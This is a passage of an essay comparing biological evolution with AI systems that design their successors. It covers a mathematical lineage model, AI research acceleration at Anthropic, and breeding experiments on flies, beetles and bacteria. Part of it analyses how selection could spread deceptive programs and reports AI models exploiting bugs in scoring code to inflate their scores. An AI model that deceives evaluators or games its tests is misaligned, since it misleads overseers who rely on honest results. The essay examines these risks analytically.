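3. Each program also has fixed probabilities of designing particular successors. People have no control over these, because they follow from how the program runs.
4. In every generation, the quantity of each program is multiplied by its fitness and divided among its possible successors according to those probabilities.

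A program that can never produce a successor has a fitness of zero.

Harris describes this kind of change as strongly directed, but in the mathematics "directed" means only one-way. Merlin uses the word differently, to mean that helpful variants are more likely to arise than others. Harris deliberately attributes no intentions to the programs in the tree, which may be good or bad at design. The results therefore cover both competent and incompetent design, and some of the more pessimistic ones depend on the design being incompetent.

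### The lineage exponent

The simplest tree has no branches because each program designs exactly one successor. The fitnesses can be any numbers, for instance 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on towards zero. Selection cannot stop this decline because there is only one kind of program to select from at any time. Harris agrees that it seems odd for an AI to keep designing successors worse than itself, but points out that a worse program can be a necessary step towards a better one.

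Selection can act on branches, but fitness can still fall. Suppose the root has a fitness of 2 and is equally likely to design program A or program B. A has a fitness of 4, but all its descendants have a fitness of 1. B has a fitness of 1, but all its descendants have a fitness of 2. One unit of the root then produces the following population.

| Generation | A and its descendants | B and its descendants | Share of A's lineage | Mean fitness |
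|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 2.50 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 80% | 1.20 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 67% | 1.33 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 50% | 1.50 |
| 6 | 4 | 16 | 20% | 1.80 |
| 10 | 4 | 256 | 2% | 1.98 |

A does better at first because people give its successors four times as much computing power as B's. Those successors have low fitness, so mean fitness falls by more than half. It then recovers towards 2 as B's lineage takes over.

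Harris measures this kind of long-run success with the lineage exponent. Let Z_n(s) be the total quantity of descendants that one unit of program n has after s generations. The lineage exponent of n is

g_n = the limit of Z_n(s)^(1/s) as s grows without end

In words, it is the factor by which the lineage multiplies per generation, averaged over the long run. It is also the geometric mean, across generations, of the average fitness within the lineage. A's lineage stays at 4 units however long we wait, and the s-th root of 4 approaches 1 as s grows, so A has a lineage exponent of 1. B's lineage reaches 2^(s−1) units, which gives an exponent of 2. Harris proves that a lineage with a higher exponent than the rest of the population eventually makes up practically all of it. (Some lineages never settle into a steady average, and for those the proof uses upper and lower versions of the exponent.)

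A program's exponent is at least as high as that of any of its descendants, because its lineage includes theirs. A bad design decision can therefore doom a lineage long before its fitness looks poor. In one of Harris's examples, the root has a fitness of 1, and every program has two equally likely successors, one fitter and one less fit. The first step changes fitness by 1/2, the next by 1/4, and so on. A lineage that takes two good steps and then a bad one has a fitness of 1.625, well above the root's. But its descendants can never exceed 1.75, while a lineage that takes only good steps can approach 2. In the long run, only programs whose ancestors never took a bad step have surviving descendants.

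The objection from design is right that two guarantees of the biological model do not extend to programs that may redesign themselves from scratch: that mean fitness rises when mutation is negligible, and that proportions normally settle down. Selection still operates, because people give some programs more computing power than others, and the lineages that get more of it over time displace the rest. But it comes to favour programs that design successful successors, which are not always the most successful programs themselves.

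### Locked copies

Harris also identifies conditions under which mean fitness must converge to the highest reachable value. The fitness of programs in the tree must have an upper limit, and every program must have at least some minimum probability, η, of producing a locked copy. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and can only produce more copies of itself.

Locking would change the outcome of the earlier example. Suppose a tenth of A's successors are locked copies and, for simplicity, the other programs stay as they were. Generation 2 then has 0.4 units of locked copies, 3.6 units of A's other successors and 1 unit of B's. The locked copies keep A's fitness of 4, so they quadruple every generation. They make up 84 per cent of the population by generation 6 and 99 per cent by generation 10, and mean fitness approaches 4 instead of 2.

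The proof compares growth rates. If the highest reachable fitness is 4 and η is 0.1, we can consider a level just below the maximum, such as 3.9. At least a tenth of the successors of unlocked programs above 3.9 are locked copies that are also above 3.9, so the unlocked programs above that level can multiply by at most 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 per generation. Programs at or below 3.9 multiply by at most 3.9. The locked copies above 3.9 multiply by more than 3.9, so they eventually outnumber everything else. The same reasoning works for any other level below 4.

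Both parts of the condition matter. Without locking, mean fitness may fluctuate forever, even if programs are likely enough to design some successor at least as fit as themselves. Harris can then guarantee only that its long-run geometric mean will be at least η times the maximum, or 0.4 in this example. If fitness has no upper limit, a new program can be so successful that its successors greatly outnumber all the locked copies made before it, even if most of those successors are useless. With η at 0.1, close to 90 per cent of the population could have a fitness of zero at times, even though mean fitness has no upper limit.

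Locking a program requires preserving its fitness as well as its code. Preserving the code is easy, since anyone can keep an exact copy of a file, but the fitness stays the same only if people go on allocating the same computing power to each copy, no matter how old it is. If customers come to want something else, the old program's fitness falls and the guarantee no longer holds. When the guarantee does hold, nearly the whole population consists of locked copies in the long run, and only a vanishing share is still designing anything new.

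### Deception and other harmful traits

A rise in fitness benefits people only if they allocate computing power to programs that are good for them. In Harris's model, fitness may only partly predict a program's usefulness. If the average usefulness of programs at each level of fitness stays within limits and varies smoothly with fitness, overall usefulness settles at the average for programs of maximum fitness. This result fails if a single bad program can do unlimited harm, because even a tiny, shrinking share of bad programs may then cause a catastrophe.

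Deception poses a different problem because it can raise fitness directly. Suppose people allocate computing power partly by how useful they judge a program to be, and a program can gain by misleading them. In Harris's model, fitness is then the sum of contributions from capability and deception, and programs pass on the two traits independently. With locking and an upper limit to fitness, the population converges to maximum capability and maximum deception. An honest program with a capability of 3 has a fitness of 3, while an equally capable one that gains 1 from deception has a fitness of 4. If the two start out equally common and breed true, the deceptive kind will be about 18 times as common after ten generations, even if nobody intended this.

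Much of the result depends on the assumption that the two contributions are independent and add up. If deceiving people used up effort that a program needed for its real tasks, or if evaluators caught the deception often enough and cut off the program's resources, the fittest programs might be honest. The model is therefore better evidence that rewarded deception can spread alongside capability than that it will do so.

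Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computational task, so that there is no human judge to deceive. He acknowledges that programs might still exploit flaws in the criteria, and existing AI systems already do. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in June 2025 that some were getting impossibly high scores on its tasks by exploiting bugs in the scoring code. Objective criteria may therefore select for programs that fool tests instead of people. That would still be an improvement if tests are easier to repair than human judgment, but the mathematical model provides no evidence on whether they are.

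### How realistic the assumptions are

The programs in Harris's tree do not communicate, and they never adjust their designs in response to other programs or to people. AI systems have already done research that does not fit this picture. In an April 2026 experiment described in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, agents based on the company's Claude models investigated whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They repeatedly proposed and tested hypotheses, and shared their findings with agents working in parallel. The researchers measured how much of the gap the agents closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97 per cent of it in 800 cumulative hours, at a cost of about $18,000. Two human researchers had closed 23 per cent in about a week. The result did not transfer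 cleanly to production-scale models.

The model can allow for testing and revising if we treat a whole cycle of drafts as one step in the tree, but sharing between agents is a problem. If one agent's discovery changes what another designs, the probabilities are no longer fixed, and separate branches can exchange improvements. In Harris's example with two successors, a lineage that takes one bad step is doomed, but it might recover if it could copy what it lacked from a rival. Harris states that the tree rules out recombination, merged codebases and the partial reuse of earlier systems. Since designers routinely combine existing machines, this restriction may be the least realistic part of the model.

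Harris leaves out how AIs might respond to their evaluators, and this omission matters most for deception. A system that could work out how people were judging it might change its behaviour at once, whereas selection would take many generations to spread deceptive programs. Harris also leaves out how evaluators could respond, by changing their tests or withdrawing resources. It is hard to guess which side would adapt faster.

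The assumption that people control computing power is a better approximation, at least for now. In Anthropic's experiment, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. Their control could weaken without any AI seizing it. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports that Anthropic increasingly uses Claude to automate evaluations and safety audits. If developers rely on such evaluations to decide which models to build on, AI systems help set fitness as well as design successors. The assumption would fail outright if AIs obtained computing power that nobody had allocated to them. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that AI agents carried out several high-profile hacks in 2026, so this is not far-fetched.

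### How much AI already contributes to AI research

The programs in Harris's model design their successors alone, whereas people and AI systems currently share the work. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code Anthropic added to its codebase. By September its share of code contributions was above 90 per cent, according to Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026), and in the third quarter the average engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024.

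These figures show how much code AI writes, not how much it speeds up research. Anthropic warns that lines of code measure quantity over quality, and in June it reported that Claude still lagged well behind people in choosing which goals to pursue. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to estimate the research speedup from the increase in code, at a time when engineers were adding eight times as much as before. He calculated that, under standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output, though some of his colleagues disagree.

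METR then made a broader assessment, with access to Anthropic's internal data and staff from 12 August to 29 October 2026. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that the true figure could easily be 1.3 or 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Its best guess, again very uncertain, was that AI use accounted for about 80 per cent of the speed-up. Staff told METR that AI mostly helped people with their research and made few fully autonomous contributions, although there were signs that this would soon change.

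The estimate of a twofold speed-up rests partly on Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, which rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. The index may exaggerate progress on real work because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Some staff estimated that the latest internal model made them 12 times as productive, but METR considered these informal polls very weak evidence. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster.

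Anthropic had been more cautious in August. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that the company said AI made its research significantly faster, but probably not yet twice as fast. METR thought Anthropic's public risk report that month understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The two figures measure different things, because Anthropic compared its research with what it could have done without AI, while METR compared Anthropic's pace of improvement with its earlier pace.

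All of this concerns acceleration that has already happened, whereas Anthropic's statements to investors in November were largely about acceleration it expected. Its safety policy has a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI, which can be met by either observed or expected acceleration. On 2 November the company wrote in its filing for a stock-market listing that it might meet the threshold imminently, based on future models rather than current ones. In an amended filing on 10 November it said it had met the threshold, again because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Ajeya Cotra of METR had drawn a stronger conclusion from the assessment. In a comment quoted by the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, she said it looked as though Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

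Neither view implies that Claude can design its successor alone. Anthropic told investors that even if this becomes technically possible, it does not expect to be able to do it safely without meaningful human oversight or understanding. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in that forecast, and its understanding of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the assessment.

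## Experiments on living populations

Biologists can find out what sexual selection contributes to evolution by breeding animals for many generations without it. The usual method is enforced monogamy, in which experimenters give each female one randomly chosen male, so no male gains descendants by beating rivals to a mate. They also breed a second group from the same stock, in which males outnumber females, and eventually compare the two groups.

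One of the longest such experiments uses the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, whose females naturally mate with several males. *Experimental evolution supports signatures of sexual selection in genomic divergence* (Wiberg, Veltsos and colleagues, 2021) describes the procedure. The flies descend from 50 females caught in the wild, and after four years of laboratory breeding the experimenters divided them into eight lines. In four lines each female lived with one male. In the other four she lived with six and typically mated with two or three of them. In every generation the experimenters pooled a line's offspring and drew the next parents from the pool at random. Natural selection therefore continues in the monogamous lines, because a pair with many surviving offspring still contributes more flies to the pool than a pair with few. These lines also still mix their genes through sex, so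 they lack only the competition for mates.

Monogamy also removes a conflict between the sexes, which complicates the comparison. Where males compete, a male may gain from a trait that harms his mate, such as toxic seminal fluid that keeps her from mating again. Cabral and Holland (2014), in *Courtship Song Does Not Increase the Rate of Adaptation*, point out that under monogamy both partners have the same reproductive success, so a male who harms his mate harms himself. A monogamous line may therefore become more productive because its males become less harmful, even if it has lost some other benefit of sexual selection.

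After about 160 generations, the fly lines differed largely as expected. Males from the six-male lines could mate more often, did better in competition and sang a more attractive courtship song. Females' preferences for song had also changed, which fits the idea that preferences and displays evolve together. Wiberg and colleagues found that the genetic differences between the two kinds of line were concentrated in small patches of the genome, many of which contained genes linked to mating behaviour.

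The monogamous lines kept evolving too. Leigh, Thorpe and colleagues (2025), in *Sexual selection, genomic evolution and population fitness in Drosophila pseudoobscura*, compared flies from generations 85 and 200 and found signs of selection in both treatments. They found no overall difference in mutation load, the burden of harmful mutations in a population. The six-male lines had purged harmful variants more effectively on two chromosomes, but the monogamous lines had done so on the X chromosome. The monogamous lines also carried more transposable elements, stretches of DNA that copy themselves around the genome and can damage it. However, earlier work on the same lines had found that flies from the six-male lines developed more slowly and were worse at surviving hunger and drought.

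### Whether populations are worse off without it

In theory, sexual selection could help or harm a population. It helps if a male's success in mating depends on his general condition. Males with many harmful mutations then father few offspring, and the population sheds those mutations without losing many eggs, since the remaining males can fertilise all the females' eggs. It harms the population if males spend their resources on display and fighting, or injure females in the process.

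*Meta-analytic evidence that sexual selection improves population fitness* (Cally, Stuart-Fox and Holman, 2019) combined 459 measurements from 65 experiments on flies, beetles, mice, nematodes, mites, crickets and guppies. Just over half of the measurements came from experiments that used monogamy to remove sexual selection. The rest came from experiments that varied its strength, for instance by changing the ratio of males to females. To compare traits as different as lifespan and egg production, Cally and colleagues used Hedges' g, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation.

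The average effect across all traits was 0.24 in favour of sexual selection. If a trait follows a bell curve, this means an average animal from the population with more sexual selection would outdo about 59 per cent of the animals in the other population, where 50 per cent would mean no difference. For traits that directly affect a population's growth and survival, such as the number of viable offspring, the average was only 0.13, or about 55 per cent. Immunity, by contrast, was weaker under sexual selection, by 0.42.

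Even these modest benefits are uncertain. A second statistical method gave almost the same averages, but its margins of error included zero. Results varied greatly between experiments, and smaller experiments tended to report larger benefits, which could mean that journals were more likely to publish favourable results. Females benefited more under stress, for instance on food to which the animals were poorly adapted.

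The most dramatic evidence for a benefit comes from flour beetles. *Sexual selection protects against extinction* (Lumley, Michalczyk and colleagues, 2015) describes two parallel experiments in which beetles evolved under strong or weak sexual selection for about seven years. The researchers then mated brothers with sisters, generation after generation. An animal has two copies of most genes, so a harmful mutation in one copy often has little effect if the other copy works. Inbreeding exposes such mutations by producing offspring with two faulty copies.

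| Experiment | Strong sexual selection | Weak or no sexual selection | Generations before inbreeding | Average generations survived under inbreeding (strong, weak) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different sex ratios | 90 males to 10 females | 10 males to 90 females | 54 | 9.24, 6.46 |
| Several mates or one | 5 males to 1 female | 1 male to 1 female | 45 | 8.50, 6.21 |

None of the 108 families from the lines with weak or no sexual selection produced offspring beyond the tenth generation of inbreeding. Of the 108 families from the other lines, eight were still breeding after 20 generations.

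Lumley and colleagues inferred from this that competition for mates had removed harmful mutations, and later work on the beetles' DNA supports them. In *Sexual selection purges mutation load, but not overall genetic diversity*, Pointer, Nash and colleagues (2026) sequenced 84 beetles from the lines with one or five males per female, which had by then evolved for 156 generations. Beetles from the five-male lines carried fewer variants likely to disable a protein, although the lines were equally diverse overall. Mutation load was also a better predictor than mating regime of how long a line's families had survived inbreeding. But this correlation rests on only six values of mutation load, one for each line. The populations were also very small, with the genetic equivalent of at most 40 breeding adults. Some inbreeding is unavoidable in such a population, and it exposes harmful mutations that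 would stay hidden from selection in a larger one.

An experiment with larger populations found no such effect. Chmielewski, Parrett and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Evolution Under Biased Sex Ratios*, kept lines of 1,000 bulb mites for 28 generations, with either three males to each female or three females to each male. Females from both kinds of line laid similar numbers of eggs and suffered equally from inbreeding, and the lines lost rare, probably harmful variants at similar rates. The mites had far fewer generations in which to diverge than the beetles, and males in every line still competed to some extent, so these results do not contradict the beetle results outright. They suggest, however, that sexual selection does not purge harmful variants in every population.

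Purging harmful mutations also matters less for machines. Their files do not pick up copying errors in every generation as DNA does, and developers can test a change before releasing it and undo it afterwards. If the main benefit of sexual selection is to remove harmful mutations, machines lose little by not having it. In this respect the two differences partly cancel out, because deliberate design helps remove harmful changes, which animals may need mate competition to do.

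### Adapting to heat, new food and captivity

A healthy population may have little to gain from sexual selection, so several experiments have studied populations facing a new problem. Cabral and Holland used fruit flies with a mutation that reduces the wings to crumpled stumps. The males cannot sing, and they get only 43 per cent as many matings as normal males when competing with them. Cabral and Holland kept four lines of these flies and four normal lines in heat that halved reproduction within a few generations. Both groups then recovered at the same rate, with the normal lines improving by 19 per cent over the next 16 generations.

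If song advertised genes for coping with heat, the normal flies should have adapted faster than the silent ones. Perhaps the benefit was too small to detect, or perhaps females who prefer singers gain only attractive sons, as in runaway selection. But the experiment removed only one display, and the silent males could still chase and touch females and compete with each other. A population can therefore adapt just as fast without an ornament that strongly affects mating, but sexual selection as a whole may still make a difference.

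Seed beetles gave a more complicated result. *Sexual selection, environmental robustness, and evolutionary demography of maladapted populations* (Martinossi‐Allibert, Thilliez and colleagues, 2019) compared monogamous lines with lines that mated freely. In a third kind of line, males competed for mates but every female contributed one son and one daughter to the next generation, however many eggs she laid, so selection acted almost entirely on males. After 16 generations, the experimenters raised beetles from all the lines in their usual conditions, in greater heat, or on adzuki beans, a poorer food for them than their usual black-eyed beans.

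Averaged over all conditions, beetles from the freely mating lines had more offspring than those from the monogamous lines. Growing up in heat or on the poor food harmed males from the male-selected lines less than it harmed other males, but competition for mates had given females from those lines no such advantage. Martinossi-Allibert and colleagues tested the poor food only on individuals, so the experiment does not show how whole populations would have done on it.

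Tests on groups at the usual and the higher temperature show how success in competition can harm a population. The researchers compared the number of offspring a female produced after a single mating with the number she produced while living among several males and females. In the male-selected lines, females produced about 19 per cent fewer offspring in groups at both temperatures. In the freely mating lines, where females had been able to evolve defences, the reduction was 14 per cent at the usual temperature and close to zero at the higher one.

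Other experiments have had mixed results. The editorial *Sexual selection and environmental change* describes an earlier review, which concluded that sexual selection was unlikely to help populations adapt. It then lists later experiments in which sexual selection helped seed beetles adapt to a new food, flour beetles to pesticide and bulb mites to heat. By contrast, *Pesticide exposure triggers sex-specific inter- and transgenerational effects* reports that 84 generations of differing sexual selection had no noticeable direct effect on the fitness of female seed beetles.

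Zoos and conservation centres run a version of the same experiment. Chargé, Teplitsky and colleagues (2014) write in *Can sexual selection theory inform genetic management of captive populations?* that most of their breeding programmes enforce monogamy, with keepers pairing animals to avoid inbreeding and preserve genetic diversity. Chargé and colleagues cite growing evidence that captive populations can still adapt to captivity within very few generations, to the point that released animals do badly in the wild. Some biologists would like to let the animals choose their mates again, but Chargé and colleagues consider the evidence too limited to say whether this would help most species.

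### Bacteria that never mate

All these animals still reproduce sexually. *What is adaptation by natural selection?* (Lenski, 2017) describes a stricter test that removes sex as well. The microbiologist Richard Lenski began the experiment in 1988 with 12 populations of *E. coli* that could not exchange genes, so spontaneous mutation is the only source of genetic variation. The bacteria live in flasks with a limited supply of glucose. Every day the experimenters move 1 per cent of each population to fresh medium, where it grows a hundredfold over six to seven generations. They regularly freeze samples, which they can later revive to compete with living descendants.

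A typical population had increased its fitness by about 70 per cent after 50,000 generations. Fitness rose fastest at the start, in steps, when helpful mutations had large effects. The gains then slowed but did not stop. Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, ran more than 1,100 competitions with bacteria from nine of the populations. All nine became fitter between generations 40,000 and 60,000, by 5.1 per cent on average. Of two curves fitted to the earlier data, the one with an upper limit had predicted a gain of only 1.3 per cent, and the one without a limit had predicted 3.9 per cent. By 2025 the experiment had passed 82,000 generations, according to Michigan State University (2025).

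Fitness here means success in competition, which is not the same as general improvement. *The stagnation paradox* points out that the evolved populations yield fewer cells than their ancestor when each grows alone. Gains in competition also need not accumulate. Lenski describes a yeast experiment in which each new type displaced the one before it, yet the original type could beat one of its later successors, as in rock, paper, scissors. Fitness relative to the ancestor fell over the long run, although natural selection had driven every replacement.

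The lack of sex does have a disadvantage. If two helpful mutations arise in different bacteria, no descendant can have both unless one lineage happens to acquire both. Until then the two lineages compete, and one of the mutations may be lost. This happens because the bacteria have no recombination. Machines do have recombination, so in this respect they are better placed than Lenski's bacteria, which have been adapting without it for more than three decades.

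The lack of sexual selection therefore does not undermine the general inference that selection builds up adaptation. Flies, beetles and bacteria all adapted when experimenters weakened or removed sexual selection. At most, its absence made populations somewhat less healthy, and much of that harm probably came from kinds of mutations that machines do not accumulate.

The inference about costly traits is harder to defend. In the seed beetles, the cost came from males that had adapted to competing with each other. In a fruit fly experiment that Wiberg and colleagues describe, females that had evolved under monogamy for about 50 generations died sooner than ancestral females when exposed to ancestral males. This would be expected if monogamy had relaxed an arms race in which females needed defences. Machines cannot acquire harmful traits this way, so the inference depends on some other kind of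 chooser. Even among animals, competition for mates does not generally leave a population worse off, since Cally and colleagues found a small benefit on average.

### The test that separated mutation from need

Lenski's experiment relies on mutations that arise whether or not they help. Until 1943 it was far from settled that bacteria change this way. If you spread *E. coli* on a plate covered with a virus that kills them, nearly all the cells die, but a few survive and grow into resistant colonies. Many microbiologists thought that contact with the virus produced the resistance. Julian Huxley left bacteria out of the Modern Synthesis in 1942 because he thought they had no genes in the usual sense.

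Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück saw that the two explanations predict different patterns of survivors. Suppose we grow many separate cultures from a few cells each and then expose them all to the virus. If the virus causes resistance, every cell has the same tiny chance of becoming resistant when exposed. The number of survivors should vary only modestly between cultures, with a variance roughly equal to the average (a Poisson distribution). If mutations instead occur while the cultures are growing, the number of survivors depends on when they occur. A mutation in the last round of division leaves one or two resistant cells, whereas one that occurs ten divisions earlier can leave about a thousand. Most cultures should therefore have few survivors or none, and an occasional culture should have a great many.

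In one set of 20 cultures, Luria and Delbrück found no resistant cells in 11, 1 to 6 in six others, and 35, 64 and 107 in the remaining three. The average was 11.35 and the variance about 750. If exposure to the virus had caused the resistance, the chance of a given culture having no survivors would have been about 1 in 85,000, but more than half had none. To check their method, they also took ten samples from a single culture. These contained 13 to 26 resistant cells, with an average of 16.7 and a variance of about 18, so the large differences between cultures did not come from the virus or the counting.

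The same data yield the mutation rate. If p₀ is the share of cultures without any resistant cells and N is the number of cells in each, then

mutation rate = −ln(p₀) ÷ N

Here p₀ is 11/20, and −ln(0.55) is about 0.6, so the cultures averaged about 0.6 mutations each. The average number of resistant cells was much higher because a few early mutations had left many descendants. Lenski and colleagues still use this method, with antibiotics in place of a virus, to check whether mutation rates have changed during their experiment.

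Joshua and Esther Lederberg confirmed the result more directly in 1952. They pressed a piece of velvet onto a plate of bacteria that had never been exposed to the virus, then used the velvet to stamp the same pattern of cells onto several plates containing the virus. Resistant colonies appeared at the same positions on these plates, which means that resistant cells had already been growing at those positions on the original plate. By repeatedly picking cells from those positions on the original plate, the Lederbergs could isolate resistant bacteria whose ancestors had never been exposed to the virus.

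Both experiments used a threat that kills at once, so neither could detect mutations that arise in response to slower pressures such as hunger. In 1988, John Cairns and colleagues reopened the question by reporting that bacteria unable to digest lactose gained that ability when they were starving and lactose was the only food, apparently without a matching increase in useless mutations. Later experiments found that other genes in the starving cells mutated as well. As with the leucine-starved bacteria that Merlin discusses, stress had raised the mutation rate, but not specifically for the mutation that would help.

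### Uneven and targeted mutation

Blind mutations can still be very unevenly distributed, which can look like foresight. In the lines of Lenski's experiment that kept a normal mutation rate, more than half of the mutations that altered a protein fell in 2 per cent of the genes. Lenski concludes that mutations arose all over the genome and selection spread those in a few important genes. If these genes were simply more prone to mutate, the same DNA letters should often have changed in different populations. The populations had mutations in the same genes, but hardly ever the exact same mutation.

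Mutation bias can also change how often mutations are helpful. Sane, Agashe and colleagues reported in 2023 that *E. coli* lacking a certain repair gene, and therefore prone to different kinds of mutation, had a larger share of beneficial mutations than ordinary *E. coli*. Their explanation is that ordinary bacteria have already been through the kinds of mutation they produce most often, while the rarer kinds still include untested improvements. The altered strain had this larger share without any mechanism for detecting which mutations would help.

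Half of Lenski's populations evolved much higher overall mutation rates, which made them adapt slightly faster. Several later evolved lower rates, probably because most of the extra mutations with any effect were harmful. The overall increase and the altered bias change how many mutations occur, or of what kind, but neither makes a mutation more likely in the environments where it helps, so neither is directed variation in Merlin's sense.

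A study of the plant *Arabidopsis thaliana* seemed to go further. In January 2022 Grey Monroe and colleagues reported in *Nature* that mutations were half as frequent inside genes as in the DNA around them, and two-thirds less frequent in essential genes. They linked the pattern to chemical features of the DNA and its packaging, which could guide repair enzymes to where damage would matter most. On this view the plant's mutations are not random with respect to their effects, since they are rarest where they would do the most harm.

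Haoxuan Liu and Jianzhi Zhang doubted the data because Monroe and colleagues had counted far more mutations than the studies that produced it, and more than the plant's known mutation rate allows. The extra mutations had low sequencing quality and clustered in stretches where a single DNA letter repeats, which sequencing machines often misread. Liu and Zhang showed that such errors alone could produce the reported pattern. They also found no similar pattern in yeast, and none in humans after accounting for other influences. Long Wang and colleagues made related criticisms in *Nature* in 2023, and Monroe and colleagues defended their conclusion in a reply.

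The claim also faces a theoretical difficulty. A gene of 1,000 letters in *Arabidopsis* acquires roughly seven mutations per million plants in each generation. Halving that rate would spare three or four plants in a million, an advantage so small that chance would usually outweigh it. A mechanism that protects thousands of genes at once would bring a much larger advantage and could therefore evolve, so the argument does not rule out the claim. But the evidence for such a strong effect in essential genes is currently weak.

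Even if Monroe and colleagues are right, a plant that protects its essential genes from mutation is not doing what an engineer does. The protection reduces the number of harmful mutations, and so raises the proportion that are harmless, but it does not make any particular improvement more likely when the plant needs it.

The immune system comes closer. When a white blood cell called a B cell recognises an invader, it multiplies, and an enzyme starts damaging the DNA that encodes the antibody tip that grips the invader. Mutations occur there about a million times as often as elsewhere in the genome. Cells whose antibodies grip better receive signals to survive and multiply, while most of the others die. After several rounds of mutation and selection, the antibodies grip much more tightly.

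These mutations occur during an infection and in the DNA where a change could help, which arguably meets Merlin's first condition, that a helpful mutation be more likely where it helps. They do not meet the second, because most of those that affect how tightly the antibody binds weaken its binding. The process is like an engineer knowing which component to improve but not how, trying thousands of random changes, and keeping the best. Offspring do not inherit the results, because B cells do not give rise to eggs or sperm.

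### Development and borrowed DNA

Mutations change DNA, but selection acts on bodies, and the way bodies develop from DNA can make blind mutations more useful. Marc Kirschner and John Gerhart call this facilitated variation. Kaznatcheev and Kording (2022), in *Nothing makes sense in deep learning, except in the light of evolution*, explain the idea before applying it to computer programs. For example, blood vessels grow towards tissues that signal a need for oxygen, so genes do not have to specify the position of every vessel. If a mutation enlarges a muscle, the muscle sends more of these signals and vessels grow to supply it, without further mutation.

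Without such flexibility, many improvements would require several mutations at once. Suppose that a larger body is useful only with a larger heart, and that a mutation for each occurs once in a million births. If both have to occur together, they will do so once in a trillion births. If the heart instead adjusts to the body as the animal grows, one mutation is enough, and the improvement is a million times more likely. On a fitness landscape, this flexibility gives the population a path around a valley it could not have crossed.

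Without this kind of help, a population can take a very long time to gain a useful ability. Lenski's flasks have always contained plenty of citrate, but *E. coli* normally cannot feed on it when oxygen is present. One population gained the ability after about 31,000 generations. None of the others had done so by 66,000, even though each had undergone billions of mutations. The change required a DNA rearrangement that put a transport gene under new control, and the bacteria needed other mutations before they could grow well on citrate. An engineer who understood the cell could have made all these changes together.

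Facilitated variation narrows this gap but does not close it. The mutation that enlarges the muscle is still no more likely to occur in an environment where strength is useful, so the variation is not directed. It is more usable because past selection has shaped the system of development, which helps most with changes like those the lineage has met before.

The clearest exception to blindness is CRISPR, an immune system found in many bacteria. A bacterium that survives a viral attack can insert a fragment of the virus's DNA into its own. If the virus returns, the fragment guides an enzyme that cuts up matching DNA. The bacterium's descendants inherit the fragment and the immunity. Lenski counts this among a few special cases that resemble the inheritance Jean-Baptiste Lamarck proposed, in which organisms pass on characteristics they acquire during life.

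CRISPR seems to meet both of Merlin's conditions, at least in some bacteria. A cell can take up a fragment of a particular virus only when that virus is present, which is also when the fragment is useful. The main harmful alternative is storing a piece of the cell's own DNA, which would make CRISPR's enzyme attack the cell. Asaf Levy and colleagues reported in 2015 that *E. coli* takes fragments from foreign DNA much more readily than from its own chromosome. The helpful change is therefore more likely than the harmful one, even though the cell cannot foresee an attack.

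So directed variation occurs in living things as well as in engineering, and selection continues alongside it. Bacteria that have stored a useful fragment survive the next attack and multiply while others die, just as resistant mutants did in Luria and Delbrück's cultures. Lenski presumes that the CRISPR system itself evolved through ordinary natural selection. CRISPR works only against invading DNA, because the invader supplies the information needed to defeat it, so it cannot help a bacterium surrounded by citrate it cannot eat. Engineers can direct changes at a wider range of problems, including ones that no earlier machine has faced, as long as they understand them well enough to predict what a change will do.

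## Computer experiments with mate choice and guided mutation

Biologists can take competition for mates away from flies, but they cannot give bacteria a taste in partners or mutations from a source that has read about the problem. With computer programs, researchers can do both. They use evolutionary algorithms, which improve candidate solutions to a task by repeating a short loop:

1. Score every candidate in a population on the task.
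2. Choose parents, favouring candidates with high scores.
3. Make offspring by altering one parent (mutation) or joining parts of two (recombination).
4. Let the offspring replace weaker candidates, and return to step 1.

In the standard version, reproduction depends only on scores and the alterations are random, so there is no mate choice or directed variation. Researchers can add mate choice to step 2 or guidance to step 3, keep everything else the same, and see what changes.

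### Programs with preferences

In the early 1990s, the psychologists Peter Todd and Geoffrey Miller simulated individuals that inherited both traits and preferences for traits in a partner. Their populations could split into separate mating groups even though no trait helped an individual survive. António Leitão, a computer scientist at the University of Coimbra, later used inherited preferences to solve problems with genetic programming, in which the candidates are programs or formulas with a branching structure.

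Simões, Lourenço and Machado (2023), in *All You Need Is Sex for Diversity*, tested Leitão's method on three tasks. In each, the algorithm had to recover a known formula, such as x⁴ + x³ + x² + x, from its values. Every individual carries two formulas: one is its attempt at the task, and the other describes its ideal mate. Five random individuals compete, and the one with the smallest error becomes the chooser. The algorithm then draws five candidates at random, and the one whose attempt is closest to the chooser's ideal becomes the mate, however badly it does on the task. Offspring inherit a mixture of their parents' attempts and a mixture of their ideals, and both can mutate.

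This method stops requiring the mate to be good at the task and uses a preference instead. To separate the effects of these two changes, Simões and colleagues also ran a version in which the chooser mated with a random individual, and compared both with the standard method, in which both parents have to win a contest on the task. They ran each version 30 times on every task at two mutation rates, with populations of 100 over 1,500 generations.

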